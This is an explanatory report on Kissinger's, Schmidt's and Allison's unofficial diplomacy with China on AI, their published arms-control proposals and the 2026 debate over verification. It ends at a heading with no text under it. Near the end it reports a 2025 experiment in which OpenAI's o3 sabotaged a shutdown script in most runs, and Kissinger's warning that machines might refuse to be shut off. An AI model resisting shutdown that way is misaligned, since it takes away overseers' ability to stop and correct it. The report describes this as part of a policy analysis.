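# Kissinger, Schmidt and Unofficial Diplomacy with China on AI

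## The people involved and how unofficial diplomacy works

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was the US national security adviser, and later secretary of state, who negotiated the American opening to China in the early 1970s. In his last years, when he held no office, he took up artificial intelligence and argued in print and in private meetings that the United States and China should discuss its dangers. He shared this work at different times with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft; the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison; and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT. The two governments held official talks on AI in 2024 and agreed in 2026 to resume them. It is hard to establish how much the private effort contributed to this, since such work is mostly done in private.

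### The five men

Kissinger's standing in Beijing goes back to July 1971, when he was Richard Nixon's national security adviser. He flew there secretly from Pakistan for a visit on 9–11 July, according to History News Network's *Getting to Beijing*. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified papers, has released a nearly complete record of his talks there with Premier Zhou Enlai. After leaving government he founded a consulting firm, Kissinger Associates, which offered his connections to businesses willing to pay, according to Vox's *Henry Kissinger has died at 100* (2023). He also kept going back to China. When Xi Jinping received him in July 2023, Xi said he had visited more than 100 times, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023). The Chinese government calls such people "old friends",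 meaning foreigners it regards as long-standing and useful sympathisers.

Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and then its executive chairman. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which produced a 756-page report on American competitiveness in AI. By December 2025 he was running the rocket company Relativity Space, according to *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, almamater.at's account of a Harvard event where he and Allison discussed their work with Kissinger.

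Mundie, who was Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, wrote *Genesis* (2024) with Kissinger and Schmidt. It came out a year after Kissinger's death. Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, was Kissinger and Schmidt's technical partner on an earlier book, *The Age of AI* (2021).

Allison studies how great powers end up at war. In *Destined for War* (2017), he looked at sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve that ended in war. He regards China and the United States as the current case. In 2023, he and Kissinger wrote an article on AI arms control, meaning limits on dangerous AI agreed between states and modeled on the nuclear treaties.

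### The Bilderberg lecture

By his own account, Kissinger came to the subject of AI by accident at the Bilderberg conference, an annual closed-door meeting of European and North American politicians and executives. He said in 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, that he was trying to avoid a lecture on AI when Schmidt, whom he did not know well, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in.

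This is usually dated to 2016. The date comes from TIME's *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, a 2021 interview with the two men. Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, repeats TIME's date, so the two articles count as one source. The year is probably wrong. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), his first essay on AI, Kissinger wrote that the lecture took place "three years ago" and that the speaker described a program that would soon challenge the champions of the board game Go. That program, AlphaGo, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months before that year's conference. The 2015 meeting fits much better. DW reported that AI was among its listed topics, and The Local reported that both Kissinger and Schmidt were attending. Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don’t Know) About This Year’s Bilderberg Meeting* quoted the Guardian's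 observation that Schmidt sat on the steering committee and that a vice-president of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that built AlphaGo, would also attend.

The exact year matters little, but other details of the story also changed between tellings, and the later sections rely heavily on such recollections. In 2018 Kissinger wrote that the opening of the talk had made him stay, and did not mention Schmidt. He also wrote that he had organised the informal discussions that followed. According to the TIME interview, Schmidt set up "little seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks". Huttenlocher joined at the end of that period, and the three then met every Sunday afternoon for a year to write the book.

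Kissinger had a precedent in mind for these seminars. He told TIME that when nuclear weapons were new, professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met on most Saturday afternoons to discuss how to deal with them, and came up with the idea of arms control. He wanted "a number of little groups" to do the same for AI. Schmidt added that such groups already existed, some of them in China, and that somebody had to connect them. In this account, private people influence governments by working out concepts early, and officials adopt them years later. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger said one difference was that the academics of the 1950s still felt they were part of a governmental process.

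### Tracks and back channels

Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments and are conducted by serving officials. Track II talks are unofficial, usually off the record, and held between private experts and former officials of two countries. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term Track II in 1981. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join the private experts in a personal capacity. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, cites the example of a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included active and retired military officers and think-tank staff.

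These categories overlap in practice. Some writers also use "Track 1.5" for private people who act on something close to government instructions. That could describe many Chinese participants, who work at state universities and state think tanks.

A back channel is a private route by which governments pass messages or test ideas outside their formal contacts. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that people often use the term for both Track 1.5 and Track II. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, uses it more narrowly, for negotiations by people with official approval. These negotiators tend to be closer to the leader than the regular diplomats are, so they can explore more options and commit to a tentative deal. Track II participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf, though a secret Track II effort can become a back channel if its members acquire a mandate.

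Kissinger's career shows why the distinction between access to a leader and authority to bargain matters. When he went to China in 1971, he was a serving official with the president's authority, and he hid what he was doing from the secretary of state. In late 1989, months after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, he and Nixon travelled separately to Beijing as private citizens. Shi, in *As US-China ties hit new lows, are diplomatic backchannels still effective?*, writes that they went with President George H. W. Bush's blessing despite a formal ban on high-level visits, and that Nixon was believed to carry a personal message from Bush. By November 2015 Kissinger was meeting Xi as leader of a group called the China–US Track Two Dialogue, according to AP's *Henry Kissinger, Secretary Of State Under Presidents Nixon And Ford, Dies* (2023). When he visited in 2023, Washington stressed that he had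 come as a private citizen, as BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* (2023) reported; the BBC speculated that he "could act as a backchannel". There is far stronger evidence that he had access after leaving office than that he had authority to bargain, though the fame of the 1971 trip makes it easy to assume he had the same powers in 2023.

### Why governments tolerate private envoys

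Deniability is the reason practitioners mention most readily. R. David Edelman, a former US official, has taken part for seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he explained that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of such meetings, and may adopt some of it or walk away. Wanis-St. John's account of back channels adds that secrecy delays political damage at home. A leader who publicly agrees to talk with an adversary has already conceded something, and gives domestic opponents a target before there is any deal to show for it.

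Unofficial diplomacy also lets governments try out ideas without taking much of officials' time. Edelman pointed out that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies of every question. The best-documented case is about military talks rather than AI. China cut off military-to-military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, the top China official on the National Security Council at the time, told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that her side used Track II dialogues to float ideas about which topics the talks might cover and at what level, then took them "back into the formal channels" to negotiate. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks in November 2023. Beran's testimony is stronger than most because she was an official who used the channel, not one of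 the private experts who provided it.

The same episode shows the third attraction, contact when official channels have frozen, as does the trip of 1989.

Unofficial diplomacy needs a route back into government to work. USIP's specialists call these routes "transfer mechanisms", which include confidential briefings, memos and op-eds. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as Track I because officials took over the process. Scott Kennedy, who runs an economic dialogue with China at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that Track II talks can buy time and prepare the ground, but that they need government support on both sides and do not make up for a lack of leadership. Evidence that a private envoy mattered would therefore show who briefed whom and what the official did next.

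### China hawks

A China hawk is someone who sees China as an adversary to outcompete or contain, and who distrusts agreements with its government. Some hawks think any talks are a mistake. Others would accept talks limited to a shared danger, provided the United States keeps its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

Much of the disagreement is about whether talks require trust. Edelman says they require only mutual interest. James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, made a similar argument to Semafor, saying that both countries lead in AI and face threats from it, so they need some dialogue about parameters. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and thought such a channel would probably involve intellectual property theft. Theft is the better of his two objections,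 because it would count against talks even if both sides had good reason to want them. Kissinger acknowledged a version of it in 2021, when he warned that describing a danger to an adversary may teach him something he has not yet developed.

### Timeline

- June 2015 or June 2016: Kissinger heard the Bilderberg lecture.
- June 2018: he published his first essay on AI, in *The Atlantic*.
- 28 February 2019: he spoke on AI at MIT, where he said that the transparency on which arms control had depended would be hard to establish for AI, as The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019) reported. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began at about this time.
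- Late 2021: *The Age of AI* appeared. Schmidt said in December that there were no diplomatic discussions on automatic weapons. Kissinger, asked whether China's leaders were open to any, said "I don't know."
- 20 July 2023: Xi received Kissinger in Beijing.
- 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.
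- 29 November 2023: Kissinger died, aged 100.
- 14 May 2024: the official dialogue met in Geneva, for the first time. A Track II group met in Thailand the same week, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Genesis* came out the same month.
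- May 2026: Donald Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing, announced that official AI talks would resume.
- August 2026: a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing had AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
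- 19 November 2026: the two met again in Shenzhen. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The kinds of evidence

The order of events in that list suggests influence but proves very little. Any case for influence has to rely on sources that are each biased in a predictable direction.

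The men's published writing is the most reliable source. It shows what they wanted and when they said so, although a book about the need for dialogue also promotes the people who could conduct it. It doesn't show what they told Xi or whether anyone acted on what they said.

A readout is a government's summary of a meeting, and officials put into it what they want the public to notice. After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) led with Xi's call to steer "the giant ship" of relations in the right direction. The news that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI came from US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Readouts are good evidence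 that a meeting took place and of how warmly the host wanted to present it, but poor evidence of what influenced the participants.

Participants in unofficial talks know the most about them but also have the most reason to overrate their own part. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has joined Track II talks on military AI, told NPR that the 2024 nuclear agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at that level. He may be right, but Wanis-St. John came across similar claims from private peacemakers about the Israeli–Palestinian process and judged them, after the return to violence, unfounded or at least premature. He also complained of negotiators' memoirs that "take credit at the expense of analysis". Deniability makes the influence of these talks even harder to judge, because an official who borrowed an idea from a private dialogue has good reason not to admit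 it, so accounts can understate that influence as well as exaggerate it.

Official outcomes, such as a joint statement or a first round of talks, are public and easy to date. But governments rarely explain where the idea came from, and leaders like to present agreements as their own work. Outside readers are therefore tempted to credit whoever had called for the outcome beforehand.

Critics mention what the participants leave out, especially the commercial interests of men who did business in or around China. But the critics seldom attended the meetings, and those who already distrust Beijing tend to treat access to Chinese officials as proof that a visitor serves Beijing's interests. Documents might eventually settle some of these arguments. Most of the papers on Kissinger's 1971 trip did not become public until April 2001, and those were government records, which private travellers have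 no duty to keep.

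## The published case for US–China talks on AI

Between 2021 and 2024 Kissinger and his co-authors published two books and a long article calling for talks with China on AI, and Kissinger repeated the call in speeches and interviews. The proposal became much more specific. In 2021 it was a general recommendation that rival powers speak to each other regularly. By October 2023 Kissinger and Allison were suggesting the month in which Biden and Xi should meet and what each should tell the other.

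### *The Age of AI* and the "mad race"

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher began the strategic argument of *The Age of AI* with the difficulty of measuring a rival's strength. During the Cold War, each side could judge whether it was safe by counting the other's missiles. Nobody can do that with AI or cyber weapons, so neither government knows how far ahead or behind it is, and each prepares for the worst case. Gardels quotes the book's recommendations in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, a review for Noema. Leaders of rival states should talk regularly and compare their military doctrines. Nuclear states should check that hackers could not corrupt their command and early-warning systems. Adversaries should agree on ways to gain time for decisions in a crisis, and a human should always decide whether to use an advanced weapon. The three men also wanted the leading AI powers to use diplomacy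 "and the threat of force" to keep the most destructive uses of the technology from spreading.

The book was less clear about whether talks should produce enforceable limits. In passages that Gizmodo quoted, the authors wanted competition "within a framework of verifiable limits", but they also wrote that negotiation should let each side know "in general terms" what the other was doing. Verifying limits requires some form of inspection, whereas conversation is enough for a general understanding and for most of what Kissinger proposed over the next two years.

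At the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021, Kissinger explained why talks might be worthwhile. He said arms control had been a way for the two sides to "educate each other", because negotiators discovered ways of preventing catastrophe by thinking through how an agreement might be evaded. Schmidt wanted talks on AI to happen before a disaster, whereas the nuclear doctrines had come after Hiroshima and the first Soviet bomb. At the same event, Schmidt called the Trump administration's restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China a good decision, so from the start the case for talks was combined with support for keeping the US ahead. Kissinger was warier of relying on a lead. He said that no country would accept another's monopoly of a major technology, and that an advantage would not be decisive unless the country holding it could explain its purpose.

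On 16 November 2022 Kissinger spoke by video to a forum at Washington National Cathedral. He said that if the leading powers did not find ways to limit AI, it would be "simply a mad race for some catastrophe", Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. He suggested Biden might tell Xi that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions, that neither could gain a one-sided advantage, and that they should therefore agree first of all not to fight a high-tech war. Each leader would then set up a small institution to inform him about the dangers, and the two institutions could stay in touch. Anne Neuberger, then Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, was on the same program, so at least one White House official was in a position to hear the idea.

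The weak point is the claim that neither side could gain an advantage. In Ignatius's account, Kissinger asserted it without arguing for it, and it is the claim China hawks are least likely to accept.

### The interviews of May 2023

In an interview that CBS broadcast in early May 2023, Kissinger said he was trying "to call attention" to what was coming, as he had done with nuclear weapons. But he also called AI "a totally new problem intellectually", because in earlier arms races strategists could work out plausible theories of how to win. Bove, who reported the interview, noted that others were making the same comparison. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, had called in January for an agreement like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had just said the United States and China might cooperate on the danger. So any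 official who took up the idea in 2023 could have got it from several people.

Kissinger gave the most practical version of his plan in The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), the transcript of more than eight hours of interviews in late April. Each president would appoint a few advisers, who would have rapid access to each other and meet often. The presidents would review the advisers' work once or preferably twice a year. On technology, the two sides would take "baby steps towards arms control", with each presenting "controllable material about new capabilities" to the other. Asked who should serve, he named William Burns, then director of the CIA, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and said he would add an academic. Burns's position would have made the group much more like an official channel than a seminar.

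Kissinger told the magazine that he had already put this approach to American leaders and to people in China with access to Chinese leaders, but he did not say how anyone had responded. He also conceded that no president could now give an envoy the powers he had in 1971, when he "had the right to settle it" on the trip.

One of Kissinger's stories from the 1970s shows how hard it can be even to exchange information. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, brought his minister of production to a negotiation. When Kissinger began to describe what the weapons could do, the minister made so much noise that his colleagues took him out of the room, and when they brought him back he did it again. The Americans later wondered whether Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, had known what his own country's weapons could do. Exchanging information about AI is even harder, because the engineers who build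 a model do not fully know what it can do. Kissinger himself made this point about the people who set out to build office software and ended up with large language models.

He anticipated the complaint that the Chinese would "get a lot more information than they give". He answered that the attempt might fail, that the United States had to be strong enough to survive the failure, and that the alternative was worse. This does not really answer the objection, which is about what the United States would give away in the meantime. He did not offer a rule for what to disclose in any of these interviews, and the closest he came was the word "controllable".

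Kissinger's preference for opening with broad principles was deliberate. At the Economic Club of New York on 23 May 2023, he recalled that American and Chinese ambassadors had met 162 times in Warsaw before he took office, and that every round had stalled over Taiwan on the first day. The talks on his own first visit to Beijing left grievances aside and began with the state of the world. He concluded that Chinese negotiators look first for agreement on what the two sides are trying to do. He based this largely on his own success, and in 1971 a shared purpose was easier to find because both governments had a common enemy in the Soviet Union.

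### *The Path to AI Arms Control*

Kissinger and Allison's *The Path to AI Arms Control* makes the fullest published case for talks. Foreign Affairs published it on 13 October 2023, seven weeks before Kissinger died. The two men had discussed the subject with a group of technology leaders for two years. The article begins with what the United States and the Soviet Union learned as nuclear rivals.

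The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to defeat the other, but they still had interests in common. Neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Each could become the victim of a weapon stolen from the other, so each had a reason to explain how it guarded its own. American intelligence estimated that by 1962 Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Once neither side could attack without being destroyed, each also had a reason to limit itself. Step by step, the two powers informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in 1972 limited missile defenses. Kissinger and Allison thought the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 was perhaps the most important agreement. They stressed that the search for shared interests had begun while both sides were still chasing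 superiority. This matters for AI because the United States and China are not equals in it.

They then rejected three proposals prominent in 2023: Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposal for a global governing body. They thought all three repeated failed ideas from the 1940s. In 1946 the United States had offered to hand its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority if every other country gave up building them, and Gromyko had refused. They wrote that no great power had ever forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

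That is too strong, because Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser. His decision is weak support for a six-month pause, since the United States still had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union later signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly ran a huge program. Still, it shows that a great power can give up a class of weapon without submitting to a world authority. The article also treats such a pause like giving the bomb to the United Nations, which is a far larger demand.

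Kissinger and Allison saw differences between controlling AI and controlling nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, but private companies are building AI, and companies in fierce competition will give too little weight to the national interest. Inspectors can't count advances in AI as they can warheads, because the main ones happen in people's minds and in laboratories. Nuclear arms control took decades, whereas restraints on AI would have to come before countries built it into their defenses. Kissinger and Allison wrote that some experts expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years.

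They thought an agreement was possible because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models, which gave the two countries "a narrow window of opportunity" to set guidelines.

The first proposal was a private conversation between Biden and Xi, perhaps straight after the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in San Francisco that November. Each would say how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. The presidents would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others who had thought about the subject. Kissinger and Allison wanted to model it on Track II, with members chosen for judgment and fairness and without formal government endorsement. It would have been unusual for Track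 II because the presidents themselves would have set it up to prepare their next discussion, so it would have had access to both, which most unofficial dialogues lack. Much like a back channel, it would have combined this access with an informal status that left both presidents free to disown it.

At home, they wanted a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence to propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company released a new model. Their precedent was the commission that Schmidt had chaired. Scientists and national commissions from different countries would then confer, and governments would eventually negotiate an international framework with an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Unlike the world authority proposed in 1946, which they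 had dismissed, the IAEA checks what states do with their own reactors and does not take over their weapons.

The sequence doesn't fit well with their warning that AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. An inspection agency takes about as long to negotiate as anything diplomats undertake, and the article gives no date for any step after the summit. The plan makes most sense if the urgent work was meant for the early conversations. Biden and Xi did meet a month later, though that alone does not show that either was following the article.

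### Allison's Aspen paper and *Genesis*

In *The National Insecurity of AI*, a 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, Allison replied to critics who thought it "a fool's errand" to discuss these risks with China while Americans were still confused about them. He answered that the Americans and the Soviets had been just as confused when they began talking about nuclear weapons. Each would have liked to be the only nuclear power, but failing that, preferred to be one of two, and then one of a few, because a country that cannot have a monopoly still gains by keeping others out.

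He also gave the example of permissive action links, electronic locks that the United States developed to stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without the president's authorization. The United States then had an interest in the Soviet Union having something equivalent, because a lock on a Soviet warhead made Americans safer whether or not they trusted the Soviet government. The Soviets had their own reasons to use such locks. The closest equivalent in AI would probably be a method for stopping thieves from stealing a model, or for making sure that its operators can shut it down. The parallel is imperfect, because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to a rival's army.

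Allison conceded more than he had in the 2023 article, which described the differences between AI and nuclear weapons as at least as significant as the similarities. He now thought the differences more salient. He dismissed the idea of nationalizing the AI companies as "sheer fantasy". He expected Washington to have no more success limiting AI over the next decade than it had limiting social media over the last, unless there was a major catastrophe. This is awkward for his own program, because a president who can't restrain American companies has little to promise Xi. Allison also reported that American national security experts almost unanimously thought the United States must remain the leader in AI, and he took it as obvious that Xi had the same ambition for China.

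*Genesis* came out that November. Schmidt said Kissinger led the writing and finished the last chapter the week before he died, according to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*. In his review for the Spectator, the former American diplomat Mitchell Reiss highlighted two proposals. One was a supranational body that would license AI production facilities, refine datasets and regulate operations. The other was a protocol by which the United States and China would jointly manage the dangers. The first sounds much closer to the world authority that Kissinger had rejected with Allison than to the IAEA. Kissinger wrote the article with Allison and *Genesis* with Schmidt and Mundie, so the difference may come from his co-authors rather than from a change of mind.

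Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, was sympathetic but doubted both the supranational body and the protocol. He asked how the body would punish violators, and whether it would share the benefits of AI with governments that wanted to use it to suppress dissent. He saw no reason why other states would accept a subordinate position forever under the protocol. The authors themselves gave humanity a decade "at most" and thought a balance among competing states would take "a Herculean effort".

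### Can anyone verify a limit on software?

Kissinger and Allison wrote that constraints on nuclear weapons emerged where each side could check what the other was doing, and that the deployment of AI is difficult to observe. They did not explain how to get round this. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) build much of their case against AI arms control on that problem in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. They point out that in a single day one model can do a lawyer's paperwork, write scam emails and help design proteins, with no change that an inspector could see. They regard AI arms control as a category error because AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the chips, factories, talent and electricity that go into it.

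Dodge and Hochberg are surely right about the use of a model, but training is different because the largest models need great quantities of specialized chips and electricity in buildings that are hard to hide. Their own alternative to a treaty depends on knowing where the chips go, since they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent. They describe three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They take these leaks to show that nobody could enforce a treaty, but the leaks are also evidence against their own remedy.

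Verifying a treaty would be harder than blocking chip sales, however. Washington can stop a sale at a factory in an allied country without Beijing's consent, but a treaty would probably require inspectors in Chinese data centers. Counting chips would also miss improvements in efficiency. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, for under $6 million.

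Kissinger's answer, so far as he gave one, was to begin with steps that do not depend on inspection. For example, the two leaders can compare their fears, and scientists from each side can describe their safety practices. An agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches cannot be inspected either, but it has value because each side has its own reasons to honor it. This is a reasonable defense of the first steps, but the objection still applies to the later ones, the framework and the agency, which are what most people would understand by "arms control".

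### Two powers and open weights

The claim about two AI superpowers concerned who could train the best models, but the spread of dangerous capabilities depends just as much on who can run a model once it exists. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and alter it. Kissinger and Allison did not discuss this practice, although Meta, which they listed among the leading companies, had released Llama 2 this way three months before their article. In the interview with The Economist, Kissinger had guessed that such systems cost a billion dollars each and that there could be perhaps ten in the world.

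R1 was an open-weight model too. Within weeks Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia were offering it to customers, according to Dodge and Hochberg, and Nvidia had lost about $589 billion of its market value in a day. Ferguson (2026) gives a more worrying case in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution paper. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, found serious flaws in widely used operating systems, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Ferguson reports that Anthropic estimated that open-source models, foreign programs and others outside anyone's control would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, a period that began in October, counting from April.

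The nuclear comparison is weakest for AI models that have been published for download. A country that wants a bomb has to enrich uranium or make plutonium, which takes years and large installations. A published model can simply be downloaded, and its maker can't recall it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If the spread of destructive power is the main danger, an agreement between two governments would cover only part of it.

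The most capable models come first from a small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, so the two governments could agree to hold back the weights of the most dangerous ones. This would only delay the spread of such models, but even a few months would give the owners of vulnerable systems time to repair them. Ferguson wants the two countries to use their duopoly to set up a non-proliferation regime covering "Mythos-level models", and separately wants the American companies to bind themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. China would have to give something up. Dodge and Hochberg believe that Chinese developers release open models in a way meant to damage the economics of leading American companies. If so, Beijing would expect something in return for stopping, very likely chips.

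In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in July 2023 Beijing responded by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that the chip industry needs. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published in The Strategist during the San Francisco summit, expressed doubt that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system while running another one against it. Allison would presumably reply that the Americans and Soviets raced and negotiated at the same time. They did, but their non-proliferation efforts were aimed at third countries, whereas in AI China would be both a partner in the regime and the main target of American controls.

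### AI as an information technology

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks it is a mistake to compare AGI with nuclear weapons. In *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025), she classes it with the internet, radio and automation, which do harm in war only when someone connects them to a weapon or to infrastructure, and whose use a bystander can't see. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons led to treaties, some with inspectors, whereas concern about cyberwarfare led only to non-binding UN expert reports and confidence-building measures. States never restricted automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. She concludes that states will probably treat AGI as they have treated cyberwarfare and automation, because its harms are hard to see and leaders do not want to give up an advantage.

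Her history is useful because it covers what states have done with technologies that nobody could count. Her classification is open to dispute, though. Radio is a poor example of weak control, since the international regulations that divide up the spectrum are a binding treaty. States accepted it because interference hurts everyone, including whoever causes it. If some dangers of AI also hurt whoever causes them, the precedent is more encouraging than she allows. She also groups autonomous weapons with the physical technologies that have drawn stronger controls, but the only instrument she lists for them is a political declaration.

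If she is right, Kissinger's early proposals are workable but his later ones are not. She would expect states to manage informal exchanges and confidence-building measures, which are close to his "baby steps". An agency with inspectors would not fit the precedent of any information technology on her list.

Nuclear history is less reassuring than Kissinger and Allison made it seem. The ban on atmospheric tests came in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Allison notes that John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war in that crisis between one in three and even, and attributes the long peace partly to "grace and good fortune". Kissinger and Schmidt wanted an agreement before a disaster, but the precedent they relied on suggests that governments usually agree only after a scare.

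### The 2026 exchange

By mid-2026 other writers had taken up the argument. Ferguson, Kissinger's authorized biographer, published his paper on 2 June and presented it as a continuation of Kissinger's work. In a later paper, Dodge and Hochberg responded to the same idea without mentioning Ferguson, Kissinger or Allison.

Ferguson bases his case on China's fear of an American lead in AI. He argues that for at least six months the United States would have Mythos and China would not, and he compares this to 1945 to 1949, when only the Americans had the bomb. In his view, Xi has no reason to count on American restraint and might act first. Without invading Taiwan, Xi could assert a right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and dare Washington to resist, aiming eventually to control TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson therefore wants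 a détente based on an arms control agreement covering AI, "just as Kissinger recommended". He adds that the United States, which now spends more on interest than on defense, cannot afford an uncontrolled race.

Much of Ferguson's argument depends on guesses about Xi's intentions. The closest he comes to evidence is an article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that calls for more work on the risks of frontier technologies. That is far from showing a plan to seize Taiwan's chip industry. Ferguson also doesn't explain how either country would verify a limit on models like Mythos.

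Ferguson thinks China has a reason to negotiate now because it is behind, unlike the Soviets, who waited until they had caught up. Dodge and Hochberg agree that China is behind and wants an agreement, but they think this is why the United States should refuse one. They argue that an agreement would slow the United States while China caught up, and that China would cheat. In their view, American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control.

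Versailles is a strange choice for an argument about verification because, as they say themselves, the other powers knew that Germany was cheating and lacked the will to act. Their better historical example is Atoms for Peace, the plan that Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953 and that led to the IAEA, the agency Kissinger and Allison had proposed as their model. The plan shared nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, but some of the technology and the people it had trained ended up in weapons programs.

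According to a note in the paper, Claude 4.7, one of Anthropic's models, wrote most of the middle section, which contains the category-error argument and most of the recent evidence. The section's ideas, according to the note, came out of a conversation between Claude and one of the authors. Claude's role is a reason to check the examples against their original sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

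Both papers may overrate Beijing's eagerness. In 2022 Ignatius reported that, according to American officials, China would not discuss limits on its nuclear weapons until it reached parity with the United States and Russia. If it takes the same view of AI, it will talk about principles but refuse limits while it is behind. China's July 2025 plan for global AI governance, which Dodge and Hochberg treat as a bid to write the rules, is consistent with that.

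Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with Ferguson about how long an American lead can last. They cite estimates that control of the key industrial inputs will hold for five to ten years, and they believe that good policy could achieve the longer figure. Ferguson's six to eighteen months is the time others need to match a particular model, so both figures could be right. The United States might keep its advantage in chips for a decade while each dangerous capability still spreads within a year or so, in which case denying chips to China would not be enough to keep Americans safe.

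Dodge and Hochberg are closer to Kissinger on the danger that people might lose control of AI than their title suggests. Kissinger warned in 2023 that machines might soon refuse to be shut off. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to find some way to control the spread of such capabilities, but they also recommend going as fast as possible.

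Kissinger and Allison could have replied that governments would have less reason to cheat on an AI agreement than Germany had to cheat on the Treaty of Versailles. Germany gained by rearming in secret, but a government that secretly dropped its precautions against losing control of an AI system would be among the first to suffer. This reply works only if China's leaders believe in the danger. As the article's main support for that, Kissinger and Allison offered their assurance that they had spoken with "key scientists in both governments" and were confident of a productive discussion.

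## Eric Schmidt's public record on China

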